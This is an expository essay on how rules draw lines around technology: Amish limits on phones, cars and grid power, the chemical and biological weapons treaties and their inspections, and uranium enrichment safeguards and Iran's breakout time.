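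Someone who pushes too far may carry on for months or years before the church asks him to stop. A baptised member who breaks the vow and won't back down can be excommunicated and shunned, which means other members exclude him socially. Ems, a media researcher who spent three years studying Amish communities, writes in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* that shunning can be devastating. Yet Ems repeatedly met people who owned a cell phone despite their church's rule against it. Ems interprets this as leeway that members work out with their families and churches, not as cheating. Owning these phones could also be the start of the rule's collapse, since the Lancaster speaker says change usually begins with individuals acting on their own.

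### Telephones outside the house

Promoters set up fourteen telephone companies in Lancaster County between 1898 and 1912, and some Amish households installed phones. A local newspaper wrote that in emergencies the telephone "renders a divine service", while a tract circulating in the area called it "a sinful network". Several farms often shared a line, so neighbours could listen in. According to Nolt, the Amish households disconnected their phones together in 1910, after gossip on the lines caused a series of quarrels. A synopsis of Umble's *Holding the Line* at Blackwell's dates the ban to 1909, and the dispute ran through both years.

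Another objection, besides gossip, was that a telephone call leaves out gestures, dress and silence, all of which matter in Amish conversation. According to Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?*, Umble also argued that the telephone weakened visiting, a custom that helped maintain the community's standards. In 1907 the Old Order Mennonites, a closely related group in the same county, reached a different compromise, letting ordinary members have telephones but forbidding the clergy to own them.

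The Amish drew a use-based line, restricting where telephones were kept rather than the telephones themselves. Families soon put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes, where they could make calls without the phone interrupting supper. Over time, business owners moved their phones closer to their shops. Some still advertise 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning as the best time to call, when the owner stands beside an outdoor phone. Peaceful Societies (2007) reported that Amish men had told a Lancaster newspaper that phone use had become ubiquitous, but that the churches still generally disapproved of phones in the home. By then, the rule against home phones had lasted almost a century.

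### Riding in cars without owning one

The rule against owning cars is harder to date, but it distinguished Amish groups soon after 1927, when a split in Somerset County, Pennsylvania, produced the Beachy Amish. They kept plain dress but soon adopted cars and electricity, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline*.

An Amish publication that Nolt quotes calls using a car "hardly wrong in itself" but objects to free use, which sends family members off in all directions to lead separate lives. In *Amish Technology*, Wetmore (2007) adds that the Amish expect a technology to reinforce their values as well as conform to them. Buggies do this by keeping people roughly equal. Peaceful Societies, in a summary of Wetmore's article, explains that buggies all go at 10 or 12 miles an hour and look much alike, whereas a car lets its owner show off.

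Most churches let members ride in cars but not own them, so members hire non-Amish drivers. This rule makes sense if the danger is unrestricted use, though outsiders often find it hypocritical. Someone who has to find and pay a driver will probably make fewer trips, and can't easily go into town on an impulse. The passenger also depends on another person, which Nolt sees as much of the rule's purpose.

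The rule can cause hardship. Time described an Ohio father, Andrew Yoder, who had to take his small daughter 15 miles by buggy to see a doctor twice a week. At buggy speed, the trip takes well over an hour each way.

Amish business owners have extended the idea of using technology through somebody else. Ems interviewed five of them in northern Indiana for an earlier article, *Amish Workarounds* (2014), and found that they relied on non-Amish people to build websites and do online banking. One group of shop owners was considering taking on a non-Amish majority owner so that the business could use more technology. Nolt says that a company with a 51 percent non-Amish stake might operate well outside the Ordnung. The Amish partner gives up control, as the principle requires, but the principle then hardly limits what the business does.

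### Power without the public grid

Old Order churches began to ban connections to the electrical grid in 1920 and continued over the next ten years, according to Geauga Maple Leaf's *Glimpse of Yesteryear* (2014). They kept using batteries. Nolt explains that they objected to the grid connection, not to electricity itself. A household with a socket in every room is ready to plug in anything, so the decision to accept each new device is more or less made in advance. With batteries or bottled gas, people decide that they want a device before they arrange power for it.

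This is an input-based line, and Amish workshops found they could work within it by using compressed air. The Technium describes one workshop where a diesel engine drives a compressor that fills a large tank with pressurized air. Pipes and rubber hoses carry the air to the tools, which run on it instead of electric motors. Compressed air also had a useful limitation. One minister, quoted in the summary of Wetmore's article, said that no Amish person had yet figured out how to run a television with an air compressor.

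An inverter converts current from a battery or generator into the kind that comes out of a wall socket. Some districts allow inverters for adding machines and other business equipment, but the same current could run a television or a computer. A church that allows inverters has to depend more on its rules about particular devices, because its power supply no longer rules those devices out.

Some workshops now use ordinary electric tools. Ems visited a bishop who made furniture and ran his lights and tools on a diesel generator in a small shack. He had a smaller generator at home for the washing machine. He still rejected electricity that is always available, because it could bring television, radio and the internet into the house.

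### Differences between districts

Districts vary a great deal in what they allow, as *The Amish* (2013), a study by Kraybill, Johnson-Weiner and Nolt, documents at length. Some churches forbid indoor plumbing and even riding in vehicles, while members of others use tractors as transport, according to Amish America's *Six Examples of Amish Church Rules*. The very strict Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York won't speak into a telephone, so they ask non-Amish neighbours to make calls for them. Around Shipshewana, Indiana, cell phones have been fairly common since at least the mid-2000s.

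Rules also tend to loosen with distance from the home. A church may forbid a woodworker to use power tools in his home workshop but allow a contractor to use them on a building site. Schools are the strictest places, and most have only a clock, a stove and a hand pump. These differences suggest that the Amish are worried about children and family life, since location probably wouldn't matter if they thought machines were evil in themselves.

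Disagreements over technology can split a church. In the 1980s, most people in a northern Indiana settlement favoured kerosene refrigerators, but some church leaders objected. Many of the churches accepted the refrigerators, one conservative bishop was forced out, and a small group left for southern Michigan. The researcher Dachang Cong, whose work Ems summarises, concluded that accepting the refrigerators helped keep the majority together. Refrigerators were also an easy concession, because they did not affect the buggies or plain clothes and only visitors to the house would see them.

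### Smartphones and plain computers

Amish builders started using cell phones in the early 1990s, on sites that had no landlines yet. Supporters could argue that a phone kept at work and shared among several people fitted the existing rules. But its owner could easily take it into the house in the evening, and after about 2007 cell phones also brought fast internet access, which the churches already forbade.

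In 2014 an Amish businessman warned young people in Lancaster about these phones. He thought that individuals could not make consistently good choices alone, and that a private device cut them off from other people's advice. Phones also make rules harder to enforce, because neighbours can see a car in the yard or a wire running to the house but not a phone in someone's pocket. In one Indiana home, Ems noticed a phone charger attached to a car battery beside a couple's bed.

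Economic pressure is pushing in the same direction. The Lancaster speaker said that from the 1970s the price of farms doubled or tripled in less than 15 years, and there were too few farms for all the sons. Many Amish men went into construction or small businesses, where customers expect a quick answer. The Indiana shop owners lost $200,000 by underpricing their goods before they brought in a computerised inventory system, which they kept off the internet.

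Some communities remove the functions they object to. One settlement, which sent out about 100 construction crews a day, developed a "black-box phone" that connects a landline handset to the cellular network. The mobile version sits in a plywood box and runs on power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It can't send texts or go online, it is awkward to carry, and the rest of the crew can hear the conversation. Ministers hoped it would persuade people to give up their own cell phones. Allen Hoover, a horse-and-buggy Mennonite, created the first "plain computer" in 2005. It handles documents and spreadsheets but has no internet connection or games. A service called PcFreeMail lets a furniture maker receive customers' emails by fax.

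These inventions show that a determined group can sometimes separate functions that manufacturers have combined. But they work only if members are content with them, and an ordinary smartphone is easier to use and to hide. Ems suggests that as devices do more, communities may need to revise rules based on physical features and put more emphasis on teaching people to use devices well. One Amish minister, who has a smartphone and a Facebook account, already thinks whether people use a technology is "less important than how you use it". That approach leaves more to individual self-control, which the Lancaster businessman distrusted.

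### What the growth figures can show

The Amish population of North America reached an estimated 421,200 in June 2026, up 32 percent since 2017, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. The number of districts grew from 2,363 to 3,285 over the same period. At least 85 percent of Amish children join the church as young adults.

Population growth alone is weak evidence that the technology rules work. In an interview by Yu (2026), in *Q&A*, the demographer Cory Anderson says Amish women have 6.1 children on average. With families that large, the population would grow even if half the children left. The share who stay is better evidence, and Anderson thinks even fewer people have left in recent years. Smartphones have evidently not caused an exodus. But young people may be staying partly because their churches have relaxed the rules, or because of family ties that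 have little to do with technology.

Elizabethtown College's count of the Amish includes only groups that use horse-and-buggy transport, so it leaves out the Beachy Amish. Any church that accepted cars would drop out of the count, so the figures can't show how often churches abandon the rule against cars.

### Choice, and help from outside

Amish refusal is voluntary in that nobody has to be baptised, and people who never join have broken no vow. But children live under the rules long before they can choose. The Old Order Amish forbid high school, and young people who leave may have to start again with little formal education and most of their relatives still in the church. Baptised members who leave also risk being shunned. The high retention rate probably reflects the difficulty of leaving as well as satisfaction with Amish life.

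The Amish example also gives little evidence of whether outsiders would accept the same limits. Anderson found only 154 people who had joined the Amish over the past 70 or 80 years. Nearly everyone who keeps the rules grew up with them, in a district small enough for neighbours to notice what others do.

The Amish also depend on a larger society that has not refused these technologies. They hire its drivers, buy its diesel engines and sell furniture to its online customers. Their rules forbid joining the military, so they leave the country's defence to other people. This makes refusal much easier for them than it would be for a whole country, which would have no outside drivers to hire if it gave up cars.

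## Chemical and biological weapons: a ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans its 193 members from ever making, keeping or using chemical weapons, but none of them has given up its chemical industry. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of poison gas in war, so its members could legally stockpile large amounts of it, and several did. The Convention bans the stocks too, which makes it harder to tell what is prohibited. Gas released over a trench is obviously a weapon, but a tank of toxic liquid might be a weapon or the raw material for a plastic.

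### The general purpose criterion

Lawyers call the drafters' solution the general purpose criterion. The Convention counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". This wording comes from Article II, as published by the OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections from The Hague. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes are:

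- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work;
- protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks;
- military uses that don't depend on poisoning anyone, such as burning a toxic rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* stresses that prohibition is the default. The ban therefore covers a new poison as soon as someone invents it, whereas a ban on named poisons would have to be updated to include it.

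Intentions are hard to prove, so the article also requires the "types and quantities" of a chemical to fit its stated purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs very little nerve agent. If it has tonnes, inspectors can conclude that the stated purpose is false without having to prove what the laboratory intends. The condition is much less helpful when the peaceful use also needs tonnes.

This line is also based on use, but it applies before the forbidden use begins, unlike the cinema's rule against recording. A government breaks the Convention as soon as it makes or stores a chemical for use as a weapon.

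### Declarations and inspections

Inspectors could not check every building that contains something poisonous, so the Convention has three lists of chemicals, called Schedules, which they use to decide where to look. According to their introduction, the lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so an unlisted chemical can still be a forbidden weapon.

Each member must declare any weapons it holds, any plants that made them, and the industrial sites that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. It must also declare large plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of these have equipment that could be switched to making weapons. Inspectors then visit a selection of the sites. They made 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

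| Category | What it covers | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents and close relatives with almost no other use; members may make only small amounts, under strict supervision | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Mainly key ingredients of weapons that also have some commercial uses | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Riskier chemicals that industry uses on a large scale | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Unlisted organic chemicals made in large amounts | 130 |

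These visits are cooperative. The American Chemical Society explains that the team checks whether a declaration is accurate and does not treat its hosts as suspects. By June 2014, after 17 years, inspectors had visited a little over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, so roughly three in five were still unvisited.

Challenge inspections are meant for suspected cheating. A member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused country has no right to refuse, although it can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

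No country had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any country requested a formal investigation of alleged use, the Convention's other emergency procedure. Members have preferred improvised missions, which the OPCW has sent to Syria, Ukraine, Malaysia and Britain, among other places.

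Nobody has carried out a challenge inspection in 28 years, probably partly because requesting one is risky for the accuser. If inspectors found nothing, the accused would look innocent and might demand an inspection in return. Also, 51 members had not told the OPCW where an inspection team should enter their country. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but it must be less frightening after so many years without one.

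### Destroying the declared stockpiles

Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 30,000, together most of the world's declared total. On 7 July 2023 workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed that every declared stockpile was gone. Its inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since 1997. The work finished 11 years after the treaty's final deadline, mainly because destroying old munitions safely was slow and expensive.

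Some older weapons remain. Japan abandoned many chemical munitions in China during the Second World War, and by January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items.

Major powers rarely destroy a whole class of weapons while foreign inspectors watch. But the sacrifice may have been smaller than the tonnage suggests, because well-equipped armies had protective suits and masks by then, and both countries had nuclear weapons. The total also includes only what governments chose to declare.

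### Chlorine and the war in Syria

Chlorine was the first gas to kill soldiers on a large scale in the First World War. It is also an ordinary industrial chemical, used to disinfect water and make plastics, and the world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year. It is on none of the Schedules. The Trench says this is because inspecting such volumes would be impossible and because no negotiator in the late 1980s and early 1990s believed that anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again.

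In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the Convention soon afterwards, under threat of American air strikes. By the following year, the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts how President Bashar al-Assad nevertheless went on using chemical weapons. Chlorine was an obvious choice because Syria could legally keep it for its waterworks.

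Chlorine is easy to classify as a weapon once someone has dropped it on a town. An OPCW team found in 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. An inspector who saw the same cylinders in a warehouse before the attack would have had little reason to object. The general purpose criterion made the attack illegal, but inspections had almost no chance of preventing it.

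Identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks was also a political problem. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW did this for attacks in Syria until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted to let its own staff do it. Their first report, in 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The OPCW's Executive Council condemned Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions.

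In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. The Syrian monitoring group SNHR notes that Syria remained a member and still had to admit inspectors. The penalty was mild for a government that had gassed its own citizens, and it came years after the attacks.

The investigations continued after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In January 2026 the same team reported on an October 2016 attack at Kafr Zeita, in which a helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system, injuring 35 people. The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court's.

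Syria's original declaration was badly incomplete. Inspectors had identified 26 problems with it since 2014, and by March 2026 they had resolved only 7. More than 100 sites may have been connected to the weapons programme. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that in May 2026 inspectors confirmed a hidden cache, which included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Inspectors had shown that Assad's figures were inconsistent, but they found the weapons only after a new government let them in and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

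Even a cooperative government can lose track of evidence. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then that they had gone to a local scrapyard in December. The inspectors found fragments there that may have come from the cylinders.

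In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights and approved a plan to destroy some of the newly declared material. Its staff verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Koblentz warns that the remaining work is at risk because the United States has stopped funding efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons.

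The OPCW has no standing authority to name perpetrators outside Syria, which matters for the allegations against Sudan. The United States determined in 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the year before, and a France 24 investigation found strong evidence that the army had used chlorine. A committee set up by Sudan's government reported that it had found no evidence (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). The United States wants Sudan to admit OPCW inspectors, while Sudan says it invited American experts and got no answer. The OPCW's director-general said in March 2026 that the staff could not act on their own initiative and had not received a sufficiently substantiated request. In November, African countries left Sudan out of their line-up for the Executive Council (Matiashe, 2026, *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure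 on Sudan*). Their decision was a diplomatic embarrassment for Sudan, but it does not establish whether Sudan used chemical weapons.

### Adding Novichok to the list

In March 2018 somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The Soviet Union had developed these agents during the Cold War. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Novichok agents were not on the Schedules, but the attack was still a forbidden use of a toxic chemical.

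The gap in the Schedules still mattered, because countries had no specific duty to declare small amounts of an unlisted agent. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1, and Russia proposed five. Both proposals included the Salisbury agent. According to CBW Events, which reports on OPCW meetings, the Executive Council accepted the Western proposal in January 2019 but not the Russian one, because many delegations doubted that the fifth family met the criteria. Russia then objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both to the full membership.

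The members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. They were the first additions to the Schedules since the treaty began, according to Chemistry World. They came after 22 years and followed an attempted murder. The ban also covers chemicals that are not on the Schedules, but The Trench observes that Russia tends to emphasise the Schedules over the general purpose criterion. If Russia's reading prevailed, a government could stay within the law by inventing a weapon that was not listed.

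The same issue returned with the death of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, in prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison that occurs in a South American frog and that chemists can also make. Epibatidine, which researchers had once studied as a possible painkiller, is not on the Schedules. The OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain imposed sanctions in July on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the two poisonings.

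### Tear gas and knockout gas

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas on a crowd but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. One reason is that troops under a cloud of gas can't tell what is in it and may retaliate with something worse. Another is that armies have used tear gas to drive people out of shelter and then shoot them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a riot control agent as an unlisted chemical whose irritating or disabling effects appear rapidly and disappear soon after exposure ends. Whether its use is legal depends on what counts as warfare, and the United States has long held that its forces may use tear gas in some defensive situations, such as rescuing a downed pilot. In several instances, battlefield samples from Ukraine have contained CS, a common tear gas. Allegations against both sides are still increasing, but the samples alone can't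 show who released the gas.

The exception for law enforcement is also vague about which chemicals police may use. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by filling the building with a sedating gas related to the painkiller fentanyl. The gas killed more than 120 hostages. Unlike tear gas, which irritates the eyes and airways, it acted on the central nervous system. But the exception covers law enforcement "including" riot control, so a government could argue that police may use other chemicals too.

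Besides the danger to hostages, critics worried that if police could stock such chemicals and the equipment to spread them, an army could prepare for chemical warfare under the label of law enforcement. In December 2021 the OPCW's members voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to declare that spreading these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia voted against the declaration.

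The decision narrowed the exception without changing the treaty's text. It covers only aerosols and does not affect anaesthetics in hospitals. Its main weakness is that it reflects only the majority's understanding of the treaty, so the governments most likely to want such chemicals can say they never agreed to it.

### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is older and much shorter. It took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). Members promise not to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The chemical treaty uses essentially the same test, and a toxin such as epibatidine can fall under both treaties.

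The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate and no compulsory inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Measuring quantities also reveals less about biological weapons than about nuclear ones. Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium by weight, but a laboratory can grow a large amount of bacteria from a small sample, and vaccine makers do so legitimately.

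The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and was one of its three depositary governments. At about the same time, it began to expand its biological weapons programme enormously. Much of the work was done by Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and claimed to be developing vaccines and other civilian products. Parts of it did develop such products, which made the cover story more convincing.

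In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson at first found this plausible, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues visited the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, a pattern that is very hard to explain by contaminated meat. Independent scientists had to wait more than a decade for the access they needed to establish this.

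Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Western inspectors never got into Russia's main military laboratories.

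The lack of inspections may also have made cheating easier to justify, because a government that complied had no good way to prove it. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet scientists assumed that it was lying. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he believed in a secret American programme until he toured American sites in 1991 and found no sign of one.

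Inspectors might have made the Soviet biological weapons programme smaller or more expensive, but they might not have exposed it. Russia never declared to the OPCW any of the Novichok agents the Soviet Union had developed, even though the chemical treaty has inspectors. Members of the biological treaty spent several years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put companies' trade secrets at risk. The first objection was reasonable, given how easy it is to hide a weapons programme in a vaccine factory. But an inspection system can make cheating riskier even if it misses some cheats, and the biological treaty still has none.

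In December 2026 the members' working group met again in Geneva to discuss strengthening the treaty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the group that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to follow scientific developments, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He credited the treaty with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. He may be right, but without inspections it is hard to know how many members have complied.

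## Uranium enrichment: one process with a permitted and a forbidden range

Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium roughly as a bank accounts for money. Their job is difficult because the same kind of enrichment plant can make both fuel for a power station and material for a bomb.

Mined uranium is a mixture of isotopes, or kinds of atom of the same element. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't do so on its own. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. Most power stations today need about 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent, according to the physicist Holdren in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*.

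Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants separate them by a tiny difference in weight, usually with fast-spinning centrifuges. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them. The same machines can enrich uranium beyond 5 percent uranium-235.

A plant's size doesn't reveal its purpose either, because a bomb takes far less enrichment work than a year's fuel for a large power station. Before June 2025 Iran's plants had between two-fifths and two-thirds of the capacity needed to fuel its one nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and Russia supplied that fuel. Holdren thinks Iran may have wanted an option to build weapons, insurance against losing the Russian supply, or a start on fuelling future reactors, and most likely wanted some combination of these.

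### Why most of the effort comes early

NTI's infographic *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) explains the arithmetic with 1,000 gumballs. Seven are red, for uranium-235, and 993 are blue, for uranium-238. Enrichment removes blue gumballs and leaves the red ones.

| Share of uranium-235 | Gumballs left | Share of total effort already spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent (natural) | 1,000 | None |
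| 5 percent (reactor fuel) | 140 | 70 percent |
| 20 percent | 35 | 90 percent |
| 90 percent (weapons-grade) | 8 | 100 percent |

About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. Raising its share to 5 percent means removing 860 of the other atoms. Reaching 20 percent means removing another 105, and reaching about 90 percent takes only 27 more. Most of the unwanted material is gone by the time uranium is fit for a reactor, so the later stages have much less to process. The effort falls less steeply than these counts suggest, because no machine can remove unwanted atoms one at a time.

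Holdren calculates that enriching uranium to 5 percent takes 71 percent of the effort needed to make weapons material, and that enriching it to 60 percent takes 97 percent. The same method gives about two-thirds for reactor fuel at 4 percent. A country that makes and stores reactor fuel has therefore done most of the work of turning that uranium into weapons material, possibly without breaking any rule.

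### What the treaty forbids

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In exchange, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

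That right can include enrichment. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that "neither uranium enrichment nor the stockpiling of fissionable material" for a peaceful programme would break the treaty's ban on making weapons, as long as inspectors could check both. The Washington Examiner's *Can the NPT survive the US war on Iran?* quotes him in an argument about what the treaty allows.

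The treaty restricts the uses of enriched uranium and specifies no enrichment percentage. In principle, a member may enrich uranium to 90 percent for a research reactor if it declares the material and accepts inspections. The numerical limits come from the inspectors' working rules or from agreements with particular countries.

### What inspectors measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses measurements and inspections, called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A country declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors weigh the material, test samples and compare the results with the plant's records. Cameras and tamper-proof seals let the agency vouch for the material between visits. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge", and if it is broken, inspectors may have to reconstruct the accounts from the beginning.

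The agency classes uranium below 20 percent as low-enriched and anything at 20 percent or above as high-enriched. At around 20 percent a nuclear explosive becomes theoretically possible, though hardly practical. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives a simpler reason the line matters, which is that little of the effort needed to reach weapons grade remains at that point.

Inspectors also judge missing material against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which they cannot rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. An agency glossary published by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, sets it at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium and 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium. These figures count only the uranium-235, so a significant quantity of fuel enriched to 5 percent contains 1,500 kilograms of uranium in total.

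Just below 20 percent enrichment, a significant quantity is about 375 kilograms of uranium, but at 20 percent it drops to 125 kilograms, although the material has hardly changed. This jump matters more because some new reactor designs work best with fuel enriched to nearly 20 percent. A company that makes such fuel has done nearly nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium, but its product still counts as low-enriched. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) discusses an article in which Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists examines whether this fuel could be useful for weapons.

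Cheating at a declared plant is risky because enrichment leaves traces. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories analyse the dust particle by particle. In January 2023, samples from Iran's underground plant at Fordow contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared only 60 percent. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation.

Secret plants are a harder problem. Iraq joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but in the 1980s it ran a large undeclared enrichment programme, some of it at a site that inspectors regularly visited. They learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Still, enrichment needs big buildings, specialised equipment and often foreign suppliers, which are hard to hide for ever. Outsiders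 exposed Iran's plants at Natanz in 2002 and Fordow in 2009 before either had started enriching on any scale.

### Breakout time and the 2015 agreement with Iran

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. It depends on how many centrifuges the country has, how much uranium it has stored and how far it has already enriched that uranium. Inspectors have to visit at intervals shorter than the breakout time, or a country could produce that much between two visits.

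Breakout time doesn't include building the bomb. NTI's *Nuclear 101* also warns that it matters only if a government makes the political decision to seek weapons, and that governments probably don't plan around breakout calculations. A short breakout time is frightening mainly when other governments distrust the country. Japan has an enrichment plant and a large stock of plutonium, which can also be used in bombs, yet few people expect it to break out.

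Other governments distrusted Iran, which had hidden nuclear work for years. In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep its stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms or less. It would also remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. In return, the other parties would lift sanctions.

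The 3.67 percent cap would have been weak by itself, since enriching uranium to that level already takes almost two-thirds of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Much of the agreement's restraint came from its limits on stored uranium and centrifuges. Iran shipped nearly all its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted inspections far beyond the usual safeguards (Bunn, 2026, *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*). American officials estimated that the agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

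Inspectors could measure compliance with these limits, and for more than three years they reported that Iran was broadly keeping to them. In 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the enrichment limits for about another year. It enriched uranium above 3.67 percent in July 2019, to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. Iran had accepted the limits in return for sanctions relief, which it was no longer getting. Inspectors reported each step, so neither an unclear limit nor a lack of inspection explains the collapse.

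By June 2025 Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) says there was "no credible civilian justification" for so much of it. *The Second Imposed War* (Zimmt, 2025) estimates that Iran could have enriched its stock to 90 percent in less than two weeks.

Iran nevertheless seems not to have decided to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies still held that view in March 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* points out that Iran had been at the threshold for more than a year, and that neither Israel, the United States nor the IAEA had presented evidence of a decision to cross it. Zimmt suggests that Iran's leader held back for fear of provoking a war. Being close to a bomb could give Iran some of the deterrent effect of having one, though it also alarmed other countries.

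### Inspections after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because it had failed to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined in later that month. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

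The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that were known to be working, but it remained unclear what had happened to the uranium. In September 2025 the UN Security Council's old restrictions on Iran came back into force, including an order to stop enriching, but inspectors could not verify whether Iran had obeyed. The 2015 agreement formally ended in October.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its verification work in the country. A summary of the agency's findings from June, Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026), lists what inspectors could no longer report:

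- the size of Iran's stock of enriched uranium;
- its location and chemical form;
- the condition of the centrifuges.

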